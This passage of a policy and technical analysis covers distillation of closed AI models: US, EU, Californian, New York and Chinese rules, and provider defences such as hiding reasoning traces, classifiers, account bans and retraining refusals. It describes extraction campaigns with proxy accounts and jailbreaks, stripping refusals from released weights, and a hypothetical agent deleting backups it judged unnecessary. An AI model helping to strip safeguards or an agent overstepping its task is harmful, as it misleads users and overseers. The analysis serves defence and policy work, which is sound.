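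The claim would be worth more against a company with assets outside China. Alibaba lists its shares in New York and does business in many countries, so it has more to lose from an American judgment than a small laboratory with no foreign offices. American trade secret law can also reach conduct abroad if an act that furthered the misappropriation took place in the United States. In *Motorola v. Hytera* (2024), an appeals court in Chicago applied this rule to a Chinese radio maker that had marketed products containing Motorola's secrets at American trade shows, and allowed Motorola to recover Hytera's profits from sales around the world. But Hytera had taken source code and confidential documents, which are much easier to recognize as trade secrets than a large set of model answers that a customer paid for.

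## What governments have done about distillation and about releasing models without safeguards

Private lawsuits are a weak tool against a developer in China, which is one reason American officials have turned to sanctions and export controls. Nearly all of their work concerns whether a developer may take a closed model's answers. Different laws govern whether the developer may then publish a model without safety tuning. A developer could comply with all of the closed model's terms and still release a model that refuses nothing, or could open thousands of false accounts and release one that refuses as carefully as Claude.

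Consider how the rules apply to a hobbyist who pays for 100,000 answers from a closed American model whose terms prohibit training other models on them. The hobbyist deletes the refusals, trains an 8-billion-parameter base model on the remaining answers and posts the weights on Hugging Face for free.

### The White House memorandum

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent the heads of government departments National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4), which described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". According to the memo, as quoted by Asia Times, the campaigns involve "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaks that expose proprietary information.

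According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memo commits the administration to telling American AI companies what it knows about the campaigns, helping them coordinate, and developing best practices with them. The administration also promises to "explore a range of measures" to hold the foreign actors accountable. The memo imposes no sanctions and creates no new offence, so it has no legal effect on the hobbyist.

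The timing may explain some of this caution. The Next Web pointed out that the memo came three weeks before a planned summit between President Trump and President Xi. But the day after the memo, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

In *AI Distillation Attacks*, the policy institute IAPS called for further measures: specific ways to hold the companies accountable and a policy on how distillation relates to their access to advanced chips. Trump later signed NSPM-11, a directive on military AI that also orders agencies to protect American models from Chinese distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

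### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The main bill in Congress is H.R. 8283, which Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, both Republicans, introduced in the House on 15 April. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a "model extraction attack" means extracting a closed American model's capabilities without authorization in order to build or improve another model. The person must also do one of the following:

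- get around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- use false or unauthorized credentials; or
- break terms that specifically prohibit using the outputs to train another model.

Any one of these is enough, so a customer who gives their real name and pays in full can still commit an "attack". Officials can infer the purpose from the number and pattern of requests, the coordinated use of several accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. Training that complies with the provider's terms is exempt.

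The bill covers only foreign people and organizations. It counts those based in or controlled from China or Russia as "entities of concern", along with anyone else abroad who carries out an extraction attack. It would not apply to the hobbyist if they are an American in Ohio, but if they are French and live in Lyon, officials could add them to a public list of attackers, though they would probably focus on larger attackers. The bill has no rule about safety tuning, so deleting the refusals makes no difference in either case.

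The government would have 180 days after the bill became law to identify who had carried out attacks. It would also have to identify foreign resellers that give Chinese companies access to closed models, though services that only help people get around internet censorship would not count. It would report to Congress by day 210 and publish the attackers' names on a government website for up to five years.

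One of two possible sanctions is a place on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that face export restrictions. A committee of agencies would have to vote on adding attackers to the list, but only for attacks that happen after the first assessment is complete. The vote is due by day 210, so if the assessment took the full 180 days, the committee would be voting on 30 days of conduct. A company that stopped its attacks before the assessment was complete would avoid a mandatory vote, although the government could still list it under existing powers.

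The president could also freeze the attackers' American property and ban Americans from dealing with them, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. This power does cover earlier attacks, but the president would not have to use it.

The bill's penalties apply to people who break those sanctions, such as a cloud company that knowingly keeps a blocked laboratory as a customer. The bill sets no fine or prison term for distillation itself. Under the emergency powers law, the civil penalty can reach $250,000 (more after adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A wilful violation can bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

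The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 on 22 April (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). In June, Huizenga tried to attach it to a larger bill. His version kept the same definition of an attack but gave the leading role to the Commerce Department instead of the State Department (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The bill had apparently not become law by 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass it. If Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

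### Guidance and information sharing

Two other bipartisan bills would help providers defend themselves. The AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced in October by Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, would have NIST write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by organizations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among open-model developers (Johnson 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). That definition could be the bill's most useful result, because H.R. 8283 largely leaves that definition to each provider's terms.

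The other bill would create an exception to antitrust law. Competitors that share information risk accusations of collusion, and *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites a Bloomberg report that this risk was limiting what AI companies told one another about distillation. Senators and representatives from both parties proposed the exception in July, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office. Under the bill, as summarized in the office's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), companies could share information about distillation and certain other threats, but they would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before acting together. Price-fixing and boycotts would stay illegal.

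Neither bill would impose duties on the hobbyist. Better information sharing could help a provider notice and close the hobbyist's account, but someone who buys 100,000 answers is hardly the target.

### The Entity List

The Commerce Department can add more Chinese AI companies to the Entity List without a new law. American suppliers generally need a licence to send controlled goods, software or technology to a listed company, and the department often refuses to grant one. Hansen was still calling for these sanctions against the accused laboratories in mid-November, which suggests that the government had not yet used them to punish distillation.

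Zhipu's case gives some idea of how much a listing would achieve. The Commerce Department put the company on the list in January 2025 for allegedly helping China's military modernize. According to Anthropic, Zhipu collected Claude's answers in the summer of 2026 despite the listing, and it released GLM-5.3 a few weeks later.

The listing may still have had some effect, since Zhipu might have trained an even better model with easier access to American chips. But a company that already uses false accounts has shown that it will ignore a ban on using Claude, so a listing would have to work mainly by making chips and other American technology harder to get.

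### The case for sanctions

*From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that Chinese laboratories gain a lot from distillation and lose little by it, and that providers can't change this by closing accounts. It recommends starting with the Entity List and keeping in reserve the power to freeze property. A president who can choose whether to impose sanctions can offer to withhold them if a company stops distilling. That bargain would depend on checking that the company had stopped, and mostly the American providers would be able to do that.

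Harrigan worries about who pays for AI progress. He told CyberScoop that China could stay six to twelve months behind American companies while spending 5 to 10% as much, then overtake them if the American market faltered. He gives no source for the percentage, which seems low given that Chinese companies must still do their own pre-training and reinforcement learning.

Hansen thinks sanctions would buy the United States time to develop its own models safely, and Whitesides makes a similar case for his bill. According to Just Security, Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, has testified that distillation helped cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. Other causes could also have narrowed the gap, and Meserole represents the companies that want protection. The value of extra time also depends on what the companies do with it.

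The assessment required by H.R. 8283 may be useful even without the sanctions. The government would have to examine the companies' methods and the consequences of their campaigns, and Just Security hopes this would show how much each laboratory depends on distillation, which the evidence published so far does not show.

Moolenaar's select committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee also want the government to act. The Homeland Security Committee's November report makes five groups of recommendations. One, headed "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction", takes up about a page. The other four are about building an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models, tracking which models are in use, sharing threat information, and setting lasting rules with allies. According to The Record, the committees also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.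 That would take customers away from Chinese developers whether or not anyone proved that they had distilled an American model.

### The case against, and the risk to research

Many critics of H.R. 8283 want to change it rather than abandon it. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) mainly objects that federal sanctions would depend on private contracts. Terms of service differ between providers and change often, so a company could turn a harmless experiment into an "attack" by rewriting its terms. Maldonado would limit sanctions to cases that involve both deliberate account fraud and a systematic effort to extract capabilities.

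This change would make the bill much better. Under the current definition, a Canadian graduate student could face legal risk for repeating the Alpaca experiment with a newer model, even if the student used a real name, spent only $500 and published the results. If the model were OpenAI's, the student could argue that a small research model does not violate the company's ban on competing models. But if the provider had a broader ban, the student could qualify as an "entity of concern". Stanford's own researchers would not face this risk, because the bill covers only foreigners.

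The United States government is unlikely to sanction a student over a $500 experiment, but the broad definition could still discourage research, because universities and their lawyers tend to avoid anything that might lead to sanctions. Maldonado therefore also wants explicit protection for academic research, security testing and open-source development. H.R. 8283 protects distillation that a provider permits, but that doesn't help researchers whose work providers oppose.

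The quality of evidence is another problem. Maldonado expects the public list to rely on what AI companies report about their competitors, and wants the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each company. The joint advisory, which three agencies signed, included a list of teacher models with impossible dates, and a similar mistake in a sanctions order would do more damage.

Sanctions would also affect Americans who had nothing to do with distillation. Just Security, which supports sanctions, warns that cloud companies would have to screen customers for links to blocked laboratories, and that firms with products built on Chinese open-weight models would face "hard questions". A firm that downloaded Qwen last year might be able to keep using its copy but might have to stop paying Alibaba for support. The emergency powers law also exempts informational materials, and it is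 unclear whether model weights qualify.

Sanctions also can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so they are better suited to discouraging future distillation campaigns than to undoing past ones. Other Chinese developers can learn from one laboratory's published model without contacting an American provider, and *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* concedes that sanctions on particular companies can't easily prevent this.

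The US government has its own interest in models that refuse less. Maldonado quotes a Defense Department strategy that calls for models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military uses, and cites research in which commercial models refused up to 98% of some military queries. This creates pressure to train models to refuse less. The department can lawfully do so with a model it has licensed, but that makes it harder for the government to object to weak refusals in themselves.

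On balance, there is a good case for sanctioning companies that use false identities on a large scale, if the government publishes enough evidence for others to assess. The case for sanctioning someone who has only broken a provider's terms is much weaker. Sanctions would not directly address models without refusals.

### China's response

China has twice threatened to retaliate. On 27 July, after American officials raised the possibility of investigations, sanctions and trade restrictions, its commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism", according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026). In Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson said that Chinese and American models are often released close together, which the ministry considers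 evidence against distillation. Moonshot's Randy Xian had made a similar argument about Kimi K3, and both are weak for the same reasons.

The ministry repeated the threat on 9 September, in response to the joint advisory. It also claimed that some American companies had disclosed distilling "a large number of Chinese models", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). This comparison omits the fact that DeepSeek's licence for R1 permits distillation, whereas Anthropic's terms do not.

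China has not specified its countermeasures. One possibility is restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, which Beijing has reportedly considered, according to the House committees' report. That would hurt American companies that rely on those models, but it would also achieve some of what the committees want.

The two countries may be able to reach a deal. At the July talks in Chengdu, Chinese officials left open the possibility of acting against intellectual property theft, and Xinhua reports that the two presidents have agreed to a government dialogue on AI. The countries could agree to act against false accounts and stolen credentials without settling whether distillation itself is legitimate. China already prohibits ordinary fraud, so it would find this easier to promise than a ban on distillation.

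### Releasing a model in the European Union

None of the AI laws discussed below requires the hobbyist in the example to train the model to refuse harmful requests before posting the weights. The laws focus on big companies, models that took enormous computing power to train, or services offered to the public.

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules for open-weight models. It covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a language model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. Its developer must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

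A developer that publishes the weights under a genuinely open licence is exempt from the first two duties but not from the policy or the summary. The Commission's template for the summary has questions about synthetic data, including data from distillation, and about which models produced it. So a European developer that distilled Claude might have to say so publicly, even though the Act does not prohibit distillation.

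The EU AI Act has stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must test the model, including with adversarial attacks, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. An open licence does not remove these duties. Safety tuning would be an obvious way to reduce some of the risks, but the Act doesn't limit how often a model may comply with harmful requests. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

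The hobbyist started with another company's model, so the next question is whether modifying it makes them a provider too. Under the guidelines, this normally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Suppose the hobbyist started from Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate for training is six operations for each parameter and token, so the original took about

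$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. A third of that is $2.4 \times 10^{23}$. If the hobbyist's 100,000 answers average 1,000 tokens and the student goes through them three times, the fine-tuning takes

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (3 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.4 \times 10^{19} .$$

The Act's recitals also count computing spent on generating synthetic data. Writing text takes about two operations per active parameter and token. For a teacher with 100 billion active parameters (an invented figure, since closed providers rarely disclose this), the answers add

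$$2 \times (100 \times 10^{9}) \times (1 \times 10^{8}) = 2 \times 10^{19} .$$

The total is about $3.4 \times 10^{19}$, roughly one seven-thousandth of the threshold, so the hobbyist does not become a provider. Someone who gives a model away non-commercially may fall outside these rules anyway, because the Act defines supplying a model to the market as something done in the course of business.

The rule on synthetic data does little to bring more distilled models under the Act, because it counts the computing used to write the answers but not the computing used to train the teacher. Even 3.8 trillion tokens, the implausibly high estimate for what Alibaba allegedly took from Claude, would add only about $7.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations with the same hypothetical teacher, less than a tenth of the threshold for systemic risk. A distilled model can therefore be more dangerous than one would expect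 from its computing total. The Commission can individually designate such a model as posing systemic risk, partly on the basis of its abilities.

The one-third threshold is even less likely to cover someone who removes a model's refusals. Altering GLM-5.3's weights to do this would take a tiny fraction of the computing that Zhipu used, so whoever made this more dangerous version would almost never reach the threshold. The Act puts its main duties on the original developer, which makes sense for testing and documentation but leaves nobody with a clear duty to make the altered version safe.

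### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers of such models must publish basic information about them and report serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

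SB 53 doesn't mention distillation. It sets a threshold for the total computing used to train a model, including fine-tuning and other changes to an earlier model, but no provision adds the computing used to train the teacher. Training Llama 3.1 8B took less than a hundredth of the threshold, so the hobbyist who fine-tunes it has no duties under SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act originally went further than SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 directly covered models distilled from a frontier model if the developer had spent more than $5 million on computing. The main duties applied to developers that had spent over $100 million training such models. These developers could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which came closer than anything in SB 53 to a ban on releasing dangerous models without safeguards.

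Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it, and amendments in 2026 made it similar to SB 53. The amended definition appears to rely on the $10^{26}$ threshold alone, which would exclude most distilled models. The amendments also seem to have replaced the ban on release with duties to publish plans and report incidents. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

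Even the original act would not have applied to the hobbyist, who probably spent less than $5,000. It would have mattered more for a large company that distilled a frontier model for, say, $20 million. Dropping distilled models would simplify New York's law but remove the only provision in the two states that addressed distillation.

No general federal law covers the subject. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, from a bipartisan group in the House, would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish risk reports and have licensed organizations audit them, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The revenue threshold would again exclude hobbyists.

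### China's rules for public services

China has the most direct rules about refusals, but they apply to services. Since August 2023, its Interim Measures for generative AI have covered companies that offer AI to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under technical requirements from 2024, the model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and at most 5% of a set it ought to answer. The questions cover political content as well as crime and discrimination, so a high score does not mean that the model is safe in the sense American companies use.

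The measures exclude research and development that does not provide a service to the Chinese public. They also set no refusal rate for weights that a developer only publishes, and DeepSeek was able to release R1-Zero, which had no safety training. The 95% rule would probably not apply to the hobbyist if they lived in China and only posted the weights. It would apply if they opened a public chatbot that used the model, and a model with no refusals would fail.

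The measures also require developers to use training data from lawful sources and respect intellectual property. In principle, Chinese regulators could enforce these requirements against a company that collected Claude's answers with stolen keys. They have shown no sign of doing so, but the requirements would let Beijing act on what its officials said in Chengdu without writing a new law.

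## Defences at the provider and in the released model

None of the laws above would make a hobbyist preserve a teacher model's refusals in the student, so most of the protection depends on what companies choose to do. A provider can make its model's answers harder to collect or less useful for training. The student's developer can teach the student to refuse. Whoever trains the base model can keep dangerous knowledge out of it.

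### Hiding the teacher's reasoning

Providers guard reasoning traces closely because they are such good training material. Claude now summarizes its reasoning before responding, which Anthropic says makes stolen transcripts less useful. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that in Anthropic's tests, a student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults. A student trained on summaries instead solved 71.8%.

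Summarizing the traces leads to 43 fewer repairs by the student and raises its failure rate from 19.6% to 28.2%. But a student that repairs 71.8% of the faults is still a capable programmer. Calculating how much of the benefit of training was lost to summarizing would also require the student's score before training. O’Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI got a similar result on programming and defensive security work, where students trained on exact traces outperformed students trained on summaries.

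Anthropic's comparison measures the student models, not Claude's own answers. Summarizing the reasoning that customers see should do little harm to Claude's answers, because Claude still reasons in full.

A serious drawback of hiding reasoning traces is that customers can't see how the model reached its answer. O'Shei argues that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise agents, since a trace often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. Suppose an agent told to tidy a company's files decides that the backups are unnecessary. An engineer reading the trace could stop it, but a summary might omit that step. The provider can still monitor the full trace, but it knows less than the customer about which files matter. Researchers who study how models reason also lose this information, which gives them a reason to work on open-weight models such as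 R1 instead.

Anthropic added another protection, called preserved thinking, with Claude Fable 5.1 in September. In a multi-turn conversation, the customer's software receives Claude's reasoning in encrypted form and sends it back with each new message so that Claude can continue from it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the service now checks that the instructions, tools and messages before the reasoning are the ones that produced it, and returns an error if they have changed. This check is meant to prevent encrypted reasoning from being exposed in readable form.

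The check covers every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 models, it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most abuse from new accounts.

Honest developers also edit earlier messages, for example to save money by shortening a long conversation or to give an agent new tools partway through a job. They now have to change their software or let the service discard the affected reasoning, which can greatly increase the number of tokens Claude uses. Anthropic offers its own tools for both tasks, and people who use its apps don't have to do anything. On some models, only the account that created a piece of reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it. This restriction also protects customers' privacy if a transcript leaks.

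OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, describes a similar combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, 54.0% of attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI chose the attacks used in the tests.

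### Finding and blocking distillers

Anthropic also looks for the campaigns themselves, using account metadata to link suspicious accounts to one organization so that it can act against all of them together. It uses classifiers to look for attempts to extract Claude's abilities, and when it is confident that requests belong to a campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. According to 许, the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began. Anthropic sets tighter usage limits on accounts that keep trying.

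The classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests. That sounds negligible, but honest requests probably far outnumber distillers' requests. Take a million requests, of which 1,000 come from distillers, and a classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest (all invented numbers, apart from the last, which is Anthropic's upper limit). It blocks

$$0.9 \times 1{,}000 = 900 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.001 \times 999{,}000 = 999$$

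requests from distillers and honest customers respectively. More than half of the blocked requests are then honest ones. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests that its most accurate filters block, so some customers pay for an answer they never get.

Mistakes are hard to avoid because honest and dishonest requests can look the same. The Frontier Model Forum points out that every common distillation method has harmless uses. A distiller may ask a model to grade answers and explain its criteria, but so may a company that makes software for teachers.

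Anthropic can also require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of access from countries it doesn't serve, such as China, Russia and Iran. It bans accounts that fail the check. Honest customers give up some privacy, and ordinary programmers and scientists in those countries lose a service they used for their own work.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, specifies that the estimate refers to reasoning tokens. Anthropic can only count the extraction it detects, so the true reduction could be smaller.

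Even a 99% cut in the data collected might leave enough to train on. Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens by February. One per cent of that is 1.5 to 4 billion, and DeepSeek used about 4 billion to train the six models it distilled from R1. The comparison is rough because Lambert's estimate includes answers as well as reasoning.

Providers also have a financial reason to do less to stop distillation, because distillers pay for what they use. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers.

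### Secretly altering the answers

The NSA, CISA and FBI go further in their September advisory, which recommends that American AI companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the companies behind the campaigns gain less from them. Unlike a visible refusal, a hidden change could spoil a distiller's training data.

Anthropic had already tried secret changes for a related purpose and abandoned them within days. The system card for Claude Fable 5, dated 9 June, described safeguards against using the model to develop competing frontier models. These safeguards made Claude less effective without notifying the user, for example by modifying the prompt or the model's internal state. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who quoted the passage, thought it was the first time Anthropic had announced such silent interventions.

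Researchers objected that hidden changes could distort their evaluations. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Anthropic apologized and now visibly routes suspect requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. By 11 June, Anthropic (2026) had revised the system card to match. The original card treated distillation separately from the hidden safeguards and said that users would be able to see the safeguards against it, although WinBuzzer calls the hidden safeguards a defence against distillation.

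The researchers' objection also applies to the agencies' advice. In the example above, secret changes would spoil the answers to 900 requests from dishonest customers, but also to 999 from honest ones. A researcher could then publish a wrong measurement, or a hospital's programmer could install faulty code, with no reason to suspect the model. A visible block would annoy honest customers too, but they would know to complain or use something else.

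Visible safeguards also make research harder. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes a test in which Fable 5 passed 22.0% of tasks overall, but only 17.6% of those that its safeguards redirected to Opus 4.8. The overall score combines results from two models, so it does not measure either properly. Still, the testers knew about the switch and could report it.

### Restoring refusals with the student's own words

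A developer can preserve refusals by mixing a few examples of them into the student's training data. It is less obvious how to restore refusals in a reasoning model without making it worse at reasoning.

A larger teacher can write the safety examples, but Lee and colleagues argue that its text may differ too much from what the student would write. In ThinkSafe, the student writes its own examples, in four steps:

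1. The developer collects harmful and harmless requests.
2. Before each harmful request, the developer adds an instruction saying that the request is harmful and the model should refuse. A frozen copy of the student then writes its reasoning and its refusal. It answers the harmless requests with no added instruction.
3. The classifier Llama Guard checks all the replies, and the developer discards any that it labels unsafe.
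4. The student trains on the remaining pairs with the added instruction left out, so that it learns to refuse without a reminder.

The method assumes the student can still recognize harm when it complies, which fits what Cao and colleagues found in their fine-tuned models.

Lee and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for using the student's own words. Let $p$ be the original student's probabilities for its possible replies to one request, and $\alpha$ the chance that a reply passes the safety filter. Let $p^{+}$ be the same probabilities restricted to replies that pass and rescaled to add up to 1. If the developer trains towards some other set of probabilities $r$ over passing replies, its distance from the original student is

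$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = -\ln \alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p^{+}).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. If a fifth of the student's replies pass the filter, the first term is $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.6$, whatever safe training data is used. The second term is zero only if the examples are the student's own passing replies, in the proportions the student produces them. Text from a teacher normally makes this term larger.

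The added instruction also changes those proportions slightly. Lee and colleagues accept this because a student that usually complies would otherwise produce few refusals to train on. They also note that a small distance does not guarantee good performance, so the test results matter more than the formula.

The table shows those results for Qwen3 1.7B. The first three columns give the share of harmful replies on three tests, and the last is an average over four maths and science tests.

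| Safety training | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildJailbreak | Harmless questions refused | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 36.1% | 51.1% | 1.2% | 64.9% |
| ThinkSafe | 28.7% | 9.6% | 29.2% | 2.0% | 64.4% |
| STAR-1 (larger teacher) | 37.4% | 7.7% | 46.6% | 10.8% | 65.0% |
| SafeChain (larger teacher) | 47.3% | 57.5% | 43.9% | 1.6% | 60.9% |
| DirectRefusal (refusals without reasoning) | 38.5% | 5.8% | 35.8% | 61.6% | 64.0% |

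ThinkSafe cut harmful replies by between two fifths and three quarters and lowered reasoning scores by half a point. It hardly increased refusals of harmless questions, whereas the student trained on bare refusals refused most of them. Training on SafeChain's examples made the student much worse on StrongReject, even though the examples came from a larger model and were meant to improve safety.

The smaller Qwen3 0.6B's harmful replies on HarmBench also fell, from 68.4% to 40.4%, while its reasoning score dropped by one point. Lee and colleagues also report large safety gains for models distilled from R1, which are more similar to the student models discussed earlier. But these small models still gave harmful replies to 29–40% of HarmBench requests after training, so the method only partly solves the problem.

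### Changing only the words of refusal

*SafeSteer* needs only 100 harmful requests for training and no answers from an outside model. It builds on the finding that refusals depend largely on one direction in a model's internal state.

The developer makes a copy of the model and pushes its internal state in the refusal direction at every token. This copy refuses everything, including harmless requests, so nobody would want to use it. But it can serve as a teacher. The developer has it refuse ordinary instructions and compares its probabilities with the original model's. For a token $v$, the difference is

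$$\Delta(v) = \ln \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(v)}{p_{\text{original}}(v)}.$$

If the teacher gives a refusal token a probability of 0.6 and the original gives it 0.006, the difference in log-probability is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. The tokens with the largest differences at each position each receive a vote, and the 50 tokens with the most votes become the safety tokens.

The student then writes eight replies to each of the 100 harmful requests. Training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's, but the loss includes only the 50 safety tokens:

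$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{v \in \text{safety tokens}} p_{\text{student}}(v) \ln \frac{p_{\text{student}}(v)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(v)}.$$

The words the model uses for mathematics or programming are mostly outside this set, so the loss has little direct effect on them. In the table, compliance is the average over seven safety tests, and ability is the average over five general tests.

| Model | Compliance before | Compliance after | Ability before | Ability after |
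|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.9% | 0.9% | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.6% | 1.6% | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3% | 4.1% | 63.6 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 3.5% | 63.6 | 63.2 |

(The paper prints 1.48% for Qwen2.5 after training, but its seven scores average 1.60%.)

The Qwen models became much safer, while Llama 3 8B hardly changed. Mathematics and programming scores changed little. All four models lost between one and two points on AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow everyday instructions. None of the five general tests is designed to detect needless refusals, which are worth checking for after training on a teacher that refuses everything.

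All four were ordinary chat models that already refused nearly all harmful requests. A distilled student may comply with half of such requests, and Budathoki and colleagues found that distillation can rotate the refusal direction substantially. *SafeSteer* strengthens working refusals with few resources, but these results don't show that it can rebuild them in a student that has lost most of them. There is better evidence that ThinkSafe can do this.

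### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the base model

Safety tuning teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model, so anyone who removes the refusals can get it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a base model could be safer if it had never learned the dangerous material.

Researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. To build a filter, they had a Llama model list key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons. The filter flagged any training document containing two or more of these terms. Flagged documents made up about 8% of the main training set and 9% of the smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training.

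The strong version of the filter removed every document it flagged. In the weak version, a small classifier rechecked flagged documents in the final set and kept those it judged harmless, which cut the share removed there from 9.4% to 5.0%. The classifier is meant to keep text such as advice to cover a cough, which a word list can flag because it mentions pathogens. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing used for training.

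O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version that didn't list the possible answers, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on general tests outside biology.

The group then tried to teach the missing material back to the models by training them on the documents that the filter's terms had come from. The filtered models were still resistant after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training. Earlier safeguards, added after pre-training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

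Harmless fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models' scores either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, the main alternative in the experiment, which trains a model to scramble its internal state when a forbidden subject comes up. This difference matters for distillation because training on everyday answers can wear away a student's refusals but would not teach it the biology missing from its earlier training.

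O'Brien and colleagues think running 10,000 steps would be easier than obtaining good training material. Somebody who can run 100 steps can run more, so they don't claim that the number of steps is a strong barrier in absolute terms. Good material is harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, even though they contain only harmless substitutes for the dangerous information. A filtered model could therefore be much harder to make dangerous than GLM-5.3, whose refusals may cost only a few thousand dollars to remove. But nobody has measured how much expert material it would take to make a filtered model dangerous.

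### What filtering cannot remove

A model can use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on scientific abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. An agent with web search could find such text itself. Circuit breaking helped the models resist, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with text in the prompt.

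Filtering also doesn't teach a model to refuse. Earlier studies that filtered toxic or generally harmful text from training data sometimes produced models that were easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for specialized knowledge but not for general tendencies such as toxic language or willingness to help with a crime, which don't depend on precise facts from a small set of documents.

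Filtering training data is poorly suited to preventing cyberattacks, because the code and explanations that teach a model to find and fix a fault also teach it much of what it needs to exploit one. This material is also a large part of what programmers want a model to know. Reinforcement learning can then develop the skill further through practice, which leaves no documents to filter. A developer could leave out collections of malware, but a model that has learned to program well would still have most of the ability that worries people about GLM-5.3.

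A filtered model would also be less useful to biologists, because it knows less about their field, including parts a vaccine researcher may need. Giving the model the relevant papers would help, but people who want to misuse it could do the same, so the defence is incomplete.

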